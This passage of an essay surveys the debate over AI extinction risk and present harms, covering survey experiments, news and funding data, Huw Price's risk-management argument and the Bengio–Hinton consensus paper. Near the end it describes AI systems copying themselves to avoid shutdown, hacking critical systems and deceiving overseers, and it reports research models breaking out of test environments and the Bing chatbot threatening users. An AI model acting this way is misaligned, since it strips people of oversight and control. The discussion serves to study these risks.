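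The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Under the distraction hypothesis, the ratings for present harms should have fallen, but nine of the ten changes in the table are increases. In February, people who had read about extinction rated AI as significantly more capable of causing present harms too.

The exception is the rated impact of present harms in May, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, and narrowly missing the significance threshold is not a good reason to ignore the result. But in June, with a larger sample, the rating rose by 0.11 points. The unadjusted p-value for that change was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, well above the fall seen in May. The same calculation for the June ratings of capability and likelihood on the ten-point scale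 gives intervals that also exclude a fall of much more than 0.2 points.

In the May experiment, half of the participants were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. In the June experiment, all the participants were American and rated every statement. British readers may respond differently, but with so many tests, chance is at least as likely an explanation.

Participants in June thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of both about equally. This is strange if they took the existential statements literally, since human extinction would be far worse than misinformation or lost jobs. Perhaps many could not really imagine extinction, or did not believe in it enough to rate its impact higher.

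There is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about present harms, at least for a few minutes. Hoes and Gilardi tested only five headlines in one sitting, far less than people would see over months of coverage, and did not check whether anything changed later.

Participants can also give every danger a high rating, but distraction matters most when people have to choose between dangers. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank the risks, which comes closer to a choice. They also asked about a petition for responsible AI and, in May, about support for AI policies. But in the article they discuss only the results for the three ratings.

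Hoes and Gilardi chose what their participants read, so their experiments cannot detect distraction that happens earlier, when editors decide what to publish. An editor might drop a story about wrongful accusations of fraud to make room for one about extinction, and readers would never get the chance to worry about the fraud case. The participants were also members of the public, who do not award grants or write laws. In their review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss the experiments alongside the claim of a visibility gap, and treat the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

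### Newspapers, grants and government documents

There is some evidence about each of these, though none comes from an experiment. For newspapers, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that described negative impacts of AI, and to classify those impacts.

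Societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and risks to legal rights, mainly privacy violations and discrimination, in 32.9%. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%, with somewhat higher shares in Europe and the Middle East (9.0%) and in right-leaning outlets (9.1%). These numbers are approximate. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's classifications against those of human coders, about 15% of the impacts were in a clearly wrong category. The researchers also had to leave out most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls.

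The figures combine the whole period, so they cannot show whether stories about discrimination became rarer after May 2023. But articles that mentioned existential risk could have replaced at most about one article in fourteen, even if every one of them took the place of an article about a present harm. The figures also don't measure prominence, because the researchers counted a front-page story the same as a paragraph in the business section. One present harm, environmental harm, did get less coverage than extinction, appearing in only 1.86% of the articles.

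*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a related study by the same three researchers, found a much higher figure. In the United States, 20.0% of articles on AI's negative impacts dealt with "AI system safety, failures and limitations". Not all of these were about extinction, because the category also includes ordinary unreliability. Right-leaning outlets tended to warn of mass harm or extinction in these stories, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with crude safeguards that users could easily get around.

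Figures on research funding seem at first to support the critics. *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers, reports that the largest of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), donated about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and is expected to donate $1 billion in 2026, though many of the digest's figures are best guesses from public information. The largest recent commitment to present harms is Humanity AI, which ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched in October 2025. Granted AI's *AI Ethics Grants* puts it at $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving alone gave to AI safety in 2025.

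The difference in funding is large, but it doesn't show that money was diverted from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Without the warnings about extinction, they might have given the money to one of the other causes, and there is no particular reason to think they would have spent it on biased algorithms. The ten foundations also made their commitment more than two years after the extinction statement, when a strong distraction effect should have been visible. To show diversion, a critic would have to find funders who cut their grants for work on present harms and gave the money to work on extinction.

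For regulators, the best count comes from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which examines 684 federal documents on AI, including proposed and enacted laws, from January 2020 to January 2026. An AI model had classified each document by the risks it covered and whether it described specific measures in any detail. The numbers for some of the risks follow.

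| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Loss of control, the risk closest to "AI pursuing its own goals", appears in fewer than 6% of the documents, so it evidently did not distract American officials from privacy or discrimination. Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop weapons, get more mentions than discrimination does, and a critic could cite this as evidence of distraction. But many of these capabilities would be dangerous in the hands of an ordinary criminal or a hostile state, so officials can worry about them without believing that AI might wipe out humanity.

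The critics are right that some present harms get very little attention. Environmental damage and effects on workers hardly appear in the documents, but rogue AI is just as rare there, so talk of it is hard to blame. Hung and colleagues suggest that these harms involve questions of value and distribution that the many people affected find hard to agree on.

Their count gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and it leaves out general laws on privacy or employment that apply to AI without mentioning it. It also covers only one country's federal government, so Domínguez Hernández and colleagues could still be right about international summits. Nobody appears to have done a similar count for summits.

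### How present harms can raise existential risk

The hypothesis also assumes that present harms and existential risk are separate subjects that compete for attention. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had questioned this in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, a year before the dispute over the extinction statement. They borrowed the idea of an existential risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor may not destroy humanity's prospects by itself, but it makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not kill everyone but could push them to develop or use worse weapons.

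They argued that existing AI could work in this way by changing who has power and by damaging the information people rely on. A race for AI cuts into the time for testing, gives governments a reason to invest in autonomous weapons, and makes it harder for them to cooperate on anything else. Facial recognition and similar tools give states more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them. At the extreme, this could help make a tyranny permanent, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

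Large technology companies can also become hard for governments to control. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. None of this requires AGI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented their idea as a hypothesis. They did not estimate how much any of these factors adds to the risk, and a long chain of events can be unlikely even when each step is plausible.

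Brauner and Chan (2023), who had volunteered to help write the extinction statement and collect signatures, replied to the charge of distraction in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argued that present harms and the risk of extinction have the same causes. One is that developers do not know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. An American health system, for example, used a program to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The program measured need by past spending, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them, though nobody had told it to. A far more capable system that optimized for the wrong measure could do much greater damage.

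The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles to be more efficient and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, pushing them into poverty. Brauner and Chan proposed measures that would help with both present and future systems, including independent audits, public oversight of computing power and data, and more funding for research on safety and social impact.

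They admitted that the work sometimes differs, as the health program shows. Its designers could have fixed it by choosing a better measure of need, which would have helped patients at once but taught the designers little about controlling a system that can resist correction. Similarly, the idea of risk factors gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about arms races, surveillance and disinformation, but much less reason to care about a recruitment program's preference for men, which is wrong for reasons unrelated to humanity's survival. If people campaigning against present harms made this their main argument, they would have to abandon some of those they are trying to help.

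Critics of the extinction warnings have also used the connection, but to reach the opposite conclusion. The Noema essay argued that work on present concerns, such as the military misuse of AI, would also counter longer-term existential risks. It said that if an AI system ever started a nuclear war by accident, the system would probably be flawed and not very intelligent. On this view, people can reduce the danger of extinction without making it a priority in its own right.

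Swoboda and colleagues examined the related argument that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness and greed. On this view, people have good reasons to correct those failings anyway, so scenarios of AI taking over deserve few extra resources. They accepted that many serious risks depend on human failings. But somebody has to study how a catastrophe could happen to know which failings matter most. For example, an auditor who checks a system only for bias will not find out whether it can evade human control, and has no reason to check for that unless someone has raised the possibility.

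## Huw Price's objection: the cost of wrongly dismissing a risk

The philosopher Huw Price objected that *Nature*'s editors, in their June 2023 editorial, had dismissed a possible catastrophe without considering how bad it would be if they were wrong. He first argued this in a July 2023 draft written with the historian Matthew Connelly, which also led to a joint letter in *Nature* that autumn. In May 2024, Price alone published a longer version in the peer-reviewed journal *Royal Society Open Science*.

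Price and Connelly disclosed in a footnote that they both had ties to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Connelly was its director when they wrote the draft, and Price had earlier been its academic director. They therefore had a professional interest in people taking such risks seriously, which is a reason to check their argument rather than rely on their judgement. The argument is fairly easy to check because doing so requires almost no knowledge of AI.

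In the draft they called the editorial "inappropriate and irresponsible" and appealed to *Nature* to reconsider. In the article Price dropped the appeal, called the dismissal "little short of reckless", and added replies to two objections. He also gave the argument a slogan, "big bang, low bar", which he hoped would become as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

### Who has to prove what

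Price starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors, for example, test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because a needless blood test does much less harm than sending someone home with a heart attack. Dismissing a real danger is a false negative, and a false alarm is a false positive. Criminal courts try harder to avoid false positives. The prosecution has to prove its case, because letting some guilty people go is considered better than convicting the innocent.

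Both examples come from *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007), in which the philosopher of science Heather Douglas argued that scientists, like everyone else, should think about what will happen if they are wrong. Her main example is a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats the poison dioxin for two years and then looked for tumours in their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same liver slides and reached different conclusions about how many showed cancer. Regulators may allow too much dioxin if scientists count the doubtful slides as healthy, or impose unnecessary rules if scientists count them as cancerous. Scientists cannot decide from the slides alone which mistake to take more care to avoid.

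Douglas was writing about scientists whose results inform public policy. Price extended her point to journal editors. In an established industry, particular officials have to decide whether a warning is serious. AI had no institutions to do this yet, he wrote, so the duty fell on anyone with enough influence over the discussion, including the world's leading scientific journal. This seems reasonable, though an editor's mistake does less direct damage than a toxicologist's, because it affects policy only if other people follow the editor's advice.

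Price concluded that people who dismiss the risk must meet a much higher standard of proof than those who urge others to take it seriously. He did not think the editors could have met it. Experts such as Stuart Russell had raised the concern, and *Nature* had not assembled comparable expertise on the other side. Price accepted that some major figures in AI doubt the risk, but asked whether they had estimated the chance that they were wrong.

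Other writers put the burden of proof elsewhere. The investor Marc Andreessen holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. According to the reconstruction of his argument in *Why They Disagree* (2025), he considers the claim that AI will destroy humanity extraordinary. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) puts the burden on developers to prove that their systems are safe for as long as they operate.

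Andreessen and Price disagree less than they seem to, because Andreessen's rule is about what to believe, while Price is asking when a risk can safely be ignored. A doctor may think a patient's chest pain is only indigestion and still order a heart test. Similarly, someone can find the evidence for an AI catastrophe unconvincing and still agree with Price that it is too soon to drop the subject.

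### The Challenger engineers

Price's main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers agreed at first. Then one NASA official said he was "appalled", another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and the managers overruled their engineers.

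Price concluded from this that people should listen to experts, expect them to bring unwelcome news, and disregard attacks on their motives unless these bear on their credibility. He thought *Nature*'s editors got this wrong when they compared the warnings to a magician's trick. But his exception covers the heads of AI companies who signed the extinction statement.

He admitted that the cases differ. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system whose failure they predicted, while AGI was "not launching tomorrow". The engineers also had better evidence than people who feared extinction from AI in 2023, who had to argue mainly from how future systems might behave. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the accident, describes how O-rings had already eroded on earlier flights. Officials took the safe return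 of those flights as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. After one flight, on which a ring had eroded by a third of its radius, they claimed "a safety factor of three", even though the rings were not designed to erode at all.

### How low is the bar?

Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

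Price wanted a much safer standard for AI and suggested using that of commercial aviation. He assumed about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, which gives roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He called this "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

By his own principle, this bound is far too high, because it takes no account of how many people would die. A common way to do so is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths, which gives the expected deaths. With 8 billion lives at stake, a chance of 1 in 10 million corresponds to 800 expected deaths. The managers' figure for the Shuttle, with seven people on board, corresponds to 7 ÷ 100,000, or 0.00007. For AI to be no worse than that, the probability of extinction would have to be at most

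0.00007 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 114 trillion.

This is about 11 million times stricter than the standard Price took from aviation. The physicist Adrian Kent had obtained a similar result for a different danger in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists had calculated that the chance was below 1 in 50 million over ten years, and called this a safe limit. Kent replied that, with 6 billion people alive, the limit still allowed 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. From British rules on radioactive waste, he derived a maximum acceptable risk of 1 in 1,000 trillion per year, or much less if the lives of future generations count.

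Kent also recalled the physicist Arthur Compton's reported remark that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, but could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. The table compares these standards, all recalculated for today's population, with the natural risk from asteroids.

| Standard or risk | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
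|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit for the bomb tests | 3 in 1 million | 24,000 |
| Price's figure from aviation | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Physicists' limit for the Brookhaven collider | 1 in 50 million over ten years | 160 |
| Extinction by an asteroid | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion per year | 8 to 80 per year |
| Shuttle managers' figure, adjusted for lives at stake | 1 in 114 trillion | 0.00007 |
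| Kent's limit, from rules on radioactive waste | 1 in 1,000 trillion per year | 0.000008 per year |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because only some give a chance per year. Price did not say whether his figure applied to a year, to each new AI system, or to the whole future of AI, and these are very different standards.

Nobody could show that a new technology meets the two strictest standards. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a chance of one in a billion, that is only the chance if their argument is sound. The full probability is

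P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X means that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it does. The total is then about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. One chance in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all faced the scrutiny that leading journals do.

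To show that the risk is below 1 in 114 trillion with an argument that reliable, one would have to know that the chance of catastrophe was under 1 in 114 billion even if the argument was wrong. Several independent arguments can reduce the problem. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider gave three separate reasons why black holes would not destroy the Earth, but they had well-tested theories and observations of stars to work with, and there is nothing similar for AI.

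The bar is useless as a limit on what people may build, since hardly any new technology could pass it. It works better for the purpose Price had in mind. Someone who tells the public to stop discussing a danger because it is too unlikely is claiming more certainty than anyone can have. But the bar doesn't help determine how much attention or money the danger deserves, because a chance of one in a billion and a chance of one in twenty are both far above it and call for very different responses.

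### Pascal's mugging and the weak probabilities

Price expected critics to object that his principle would let anyone block anything by describing a bad enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will do it. That still gives Pascal an expected 100 happy days in exchange for money worth one happy day, so he hands over the wallet.

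Price called this a reasonable point but replied that, in practice, people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and the mugger has none. He added that the problem does not arise for AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". As evidence, he cited a 2021 survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users already take the risk seriously.

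If those probabilities are even roughly right, the second answer succeeds, but it also makes the slogan less important, because a 5% chance of extinction is worrying even by ordinary standards. Engineers would close a bridge with a 5% chance of collapsing, though far fewer lives would be at stake. So the case depends mostly on whether such estimates deserve any trust.

Price conceded that estimates of AI risk were imprecise and contested, but he thought the *Challenger* engineers had been in a similar position because they had no large statistical trials to draw on. They had more evidence than he suggested. Feynman reported that a safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. This did not show how an O-ring would behave in the cold, but it was enough to make the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 look absurd. No comparable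 record exists for AGI. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, written by researchers who study how to estimate such risks, describes their field as "very young and undeveloped".

Price's better reply is that people often have to decide anyway, and doing nothing is also a decision. Poor evidence doesn't favour dismissing the risk either, because evidence too weak to show that the chance is 5% is also too weak to show that it is one in a billion.

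The philosopher David Thorstad would probably resist that last step. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he criticised people who defend an implausible claim about the future by assigning it a small probability, such as 1%, and multiplying that by enormous stakes. Anyone can invent such claims. His example is a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability below 1 in 10^100. Most detailed stories about the future must be extremely unlikely, because they contradict one another. On his view, a claim starts with a negligible probability, and its supporters have to provide evidence before anyone gives it 1%.

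One of his targets, the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, replied in the comments that the carol story is nowhere near as credible as the claims under dispute, and that he had only been explaining how expected value works. That seems fair, but he thereby concedes that somebody must first argue about how plausible each story is. Ord and colleagues had made a similar concession. They wrote that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but since there is no plausible way it could, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

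Thorstad was arguing about the value of the very distant future, which could involve 10^50 people, and he did not mention Price. Price is concerned mainly with the 8 billion people now alive, so his argument depends much less on large numbers. He can also point to a specific mechanism, the loss of control over a system more capable than its makers. Critics may think this unlikely, but it is not comparable to the carols or the pencil.

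Pascal's mugging is a difficulty for everyone who reasons about small risks, including *Nature*'s editors. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) proves that every theory about uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. Under some theories, it is better to risk any gain, however great, for a tiny chance of something enormous. Under others, it is better to give up any gain, however great, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The rest allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Someone could avoid the mugger by ignoring every probability below some threshold, but their theory would then have the second or third feature.

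### The cost of false alarms

An emergency room can tolerate many false alarms because blood tests are cheap. Douglas counted unnecessary regulation as a real harm, and Kent accepted that limits as strict as his might prevent some valuable experiments. Price wrote almost nothing about the harm a false alarm over AI might do.

He came closer to the question in a paper on another episode in *Nature*'s history (Messinger, Metzler and Price 2026, in *Gatekeeping*). In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop, which would have meant cheap, clean energy. Most laboratories that tried to reproduce the result failed, and *Nature* became a centre of scepticism. A year later its editor, John Maddox, wrote that the idea of cold fusion's great economic potential had "irretrievably foundered". In the same issue his colleague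 David Lindley wondered whether "unrestrained mockery" would have put an end to cold fusion sooner.

Messinger and colleagues, some of whom work on cold fusion, found no sign that the editors had considered what the world would lose if they were wrong. They also blamed *Nature* for helping to give cold fusion such a bad name that hardly any mainstream scientists would listen to later evidence. This complaint may apply to the 2023 editorial too, since young scientists could be reluctant to work on a risk that *Nature* had associated with fearmongering.

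But the comparison also creates a problem for Price. He and his co-authors count a missed benefit as a harm, so their principle should also protect AI's possible benefits. If AI could cure common diseases, wrongly holding it back would do great harm. The think tank ITIF raised a similar worry in 2016. Price could answer that extinction is permanent while a delay can end, though it would end too late for patients who died in the meantime.

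The principle may also protect too many ideas. In 1989 an expert panel for the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would provide useful energy. Messinger and colleagues thought the panel should have asked instead for convincing evidence that there was nothing of potential interest. Almost any ambitious idea would pass that test. The panel advised against special programmes but was "sympathetic toward modest support" for careful experiments, which seems about right for a long shot with a large possible benefit.

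The same approach makes sense for AI, with more burdensome precautions requiring more evidence. In his article, Price asked only that researchers deal with short-term and long-term risks together, and that journals remind people of the basic rules of risk management. If the risk turns out to be imaginary, this will have wasted some effort and journal space. A long moratorium on AI would be far more burdensome, so it needs stronger evidence than discussion does.

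### Dismissing a risk and ranking it lower

Price's argument is directed at people who ignore a risk, and *Nature*'s editors might say that they had only given this one a lower priority. People can do that without dismissing the risk. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, asked readers to concentrate on accountability instead of AGI, but said that they took long-term risks seriously. The burden of proof that Price describes does not fall on them in the same way, but they still have to defend their ranking, and the size of the possible harm makes that harder. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 8 billion people comes to 8 million expected deaths, so they would need to argue that the chance is smaller still, or that work on the problem now would achieve little.

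The editors gave no such assurance. They told people to stop talking about the danger, but talking is a large part of what people can do about a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure or prevent. Price is right that their advice amounted to ignoring the risk, whatever they privately thought of the odds.

Price was less fair in suggesting that they had missed the principle altogether. They believed that talk of extinction was already doing harm by helping technology companies and delaying regulation, so they had considered the consequences of a false alarm. But they left out the consequences of wrongly dismissing a real risk.

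Nobody seems to have published a reply to Price. This is only weak evidence that his argument is sound, because few academics were writing on the other side. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* names a few exceptions. One of them, by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, appeared in 2022, before the editorial and Price's answer to it.

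## Science: a guest editorial in 2023 and a paper on extreme risks in 2024

On 14 July 2023, less than three weeks after *Nature*'s editorial, *Science* published a guest editorial that raised a related worry. Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that technical research alone could not make AI safe. The *Challenger* disaster illustrates the limits of technical knowledge, because the engineers knew of the danger but their managers overruled them.

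Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, had co-written the May essay that denied that extinction was an urgent priority. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She later served with Hinton and Russell as a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of the risks of advanced AI.

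Lazar and Nelson complained about where money and attention were going. AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in the young field of AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning its summit. The companies and the government were already setting research priorities. Lazar and Nelson thought the field's mostly technical agenda could not answer some of the most important questions.

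*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes the research on that agenda. Some researchers test whether a model stays reliable when its inputs change or when somebody tries to trick it. Others study the calculations inside a model to try to predict what it will do, or look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In debate, for example, one AI system defends its answer against another, often a copy of itself. A person who could not have judged the answer directly may still be able to judge which system won.

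A sociotechnical approach studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that build and use it. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list that begins with the editorial, explains that a technology's safety in practice depends on bureaucracy, human labour, social conventions and power as well as on its design. According to its summary of the editorial, Lazar and Nelson were concerned with the accountability of AI companies and the values of many different groups. In a hospital, someone taking this approach would check whether a diagnostic program is accurate, whether doctors have time to question its answers, and whether anyone would report its mistakes to the manufacturer.

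### Whose preferences train the model?

Lazar helped to organise a workshop on the approach at Stanford in November 2023. One problem discussed there, which is not from the editorial, shows what a technical fix can leave unsolved. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe how developers train a chatbot on human feedback. The developers ask people which of its answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then adjust the chatbot so that the second model gives its answers high scores.

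Even if engineers perfect the last two steps and the chatbot gives the answers that the raters liked, the company still has to decide who the raters should be and what to do when they disagree. If the raters are unlike the wider population, the training could make the chatbot less useful to the people left out and add to its existing biases.

Researchers at two AI companies presented attempts to deal with this. Google DeepMind's team held focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos in the United States, and turned the discussions into rules for a model. These rules differed in important ways from those developers had used. Anthropic's team asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to vote on principles and propose new ones. A model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own, and was slightly less biased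 on a standard test.

These results suggest that it matters who is asked, but they don't show who should decide. Workshop attendees questioned whether a company's study could make the rules legitimate, since researchers still wrote them up. They also worried that a company would favour the majority if it kept only widely accepted principles.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, connected the problem with the argument about loss of control. He and Simon Zhuang had studied a system that maximises only some of the things a person cares about. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad for that person, because the system takes resources from everything left out of its objective. For example, if three goals each start with 10 units of a resource, a system that maximises only two of them could raise those two to 15 each and cut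 the third to zero.

At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell treated the goals as belonging to different people. The same proof then implies that anyone the developers ignore will end up worse off than before. People who fear extinction often rely on this kind of reasoning about badly specified goals, so they have a reason, on their own theory, to care about who is represented. The proof assumes that the goals are independent, and some audience members pointed out that the conclusion might not follow otherwise, for instance if helping two people also helps the third.

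### An objection to the agenda, not the subject

*Nature*'s editors had told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday, as Price and Connelly complained, but Lazar and Nelson did not ask people to drop the subject of extreme risk. They wrote that "Only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers", which suggests they thought the potential dangers worth discussing. In their May essay, Lazar and colleagues had said that extreme risks should be part of the conversation but should not dominate it. They had also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported creating "god-like AI" at all. In one respect this went further than the March letter's call for a temporary pause, because a public that was asked might reject such AI permanently.

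The word "only" is the weak point in the editorial's conclusion. Technical work is almost certainly not enough, since a company in a hurry can leave a good safety method unused. But no law or public consultation can make a system follow the public's values if nobody knows how to make it follow anyone's. Lazar seems to accept this. At Stanford he called for deep technical work together with an equally good understanding of incentives and power, and his summary of the editorial, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes its target as a "narrow" technical approach.

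Some later writers go further. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the international report that Nelson advised, argues that human feedback and filters may make a model more reliable but cannot by themselves make it safe, because safety is a property of the whole system around the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons from past technological disasters, criticises even audits and documentation when they focus on the model and nobody has shown that they reduce risk.

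This is convincing for a program that advises a doctor, who can overrule it, but less so for a system that might deceive its overseers. The institution's control would then depend partly on what the model is like, and even a regulator with excellent procedures would need a technical way to find out whether the model was cooperating or only appearing to.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini sensibly propose that AI safety include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever the size of the harm or the method. A definition based on future catastrophes marginalizes work on bias and privacy. One based on the methods of safety engineering, even in a sociotechnical form, excludes theoretical work on why an AI system might seek power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people who study social harms and people who study catastrophic ones to take part in the same political discussions. Their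 definition would still exclude some of Lazar's interests, because questions about who may legitimately hold power are not only about harm.

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* cites the editorial and tries to build on common ground. It acknowledges that people with different priorities have clashed in the past, but finds that they want many of the same outcomes.

### A consensus among the worried

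In May 2024 *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. They had released the first version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, as a preprint on 24 October 2023, eight days before the Bletchley summit. The 24 authors included Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Jan Brauner, who had defended the extinction statement against the charge that it was a distraction, was one of the two main contributors.

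The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2023) announced the paper as a "consensus paper". TIME reported that its recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. The authors were endorsing what policy researchers concerned about extreme risks already believed. Hinton and Bengio's support made the proposals harder to ignore, but it was not independent evidence that the whole field agreed.

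Russell told TIME that the authors wanted to present clear thinking "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". The word "reasonably" was necessary because Pieter Abbeel was president of a robotics company, Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driving systems, and Gillian Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy. Abbeel had not signed the earlier open letters and said the paper's cautious optimism suited him better.

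### How people could lose control

Bengio and colleagues began with the race between companies to build AGI, and saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. Companies could soon afford to scale up their largest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and AI was already helping programmers to build more AI. Bengio and colleagues therefore took seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical fields "within this decade or the next".

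The danger grows when such systems act on their own. One that pursues a harmful goal, whether by design or by accident, could gain people's trust, acquire money and influence decision-makers. It could copy itself across computer networks to avoid being switched off, and break into the systems that run banks, supply chains and armed forces. If it did these things skilfully enough, people might be unable to intervene.

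People could also hand control to AI voluntarily. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, a company that checks every decision may lose to competitors that don't. Governments and armies face similar pressure. AI could then end up in charge of much of society without having schemed for it. This part of the argument is effectively sociotechnical, because competition causes most of the harm and a technically better model could make the problem worse if people were more tempted to use it.

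The authors mentioned extinction only after describing these steps, when they wrote that the outcome could be a great loss of life and the "marginalization or even extinction of humanity". The word "extinction" appears once in the main text of the preprint, and the authors gave no probability. They also wrote that misinformation and discrimination were already evident, and that there was no need to choose between dealing with present harms and preparing for new ones.

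In 2023 they had evidence for some of the steps but not for the whole sequence. Programmers had quickly adapted GPT-4 to browse the web and carry out chemistry experiments, and computer worms had spread without permission decades earlier. The remaining steps depended on what future systems could do and would tend to do. More evidence came later. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases in which research models reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. These incidents support the warnings about hacking and containment, but they do not show that a system could keep its power once people were determined to take it away.

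### A third of the budget, and a licence

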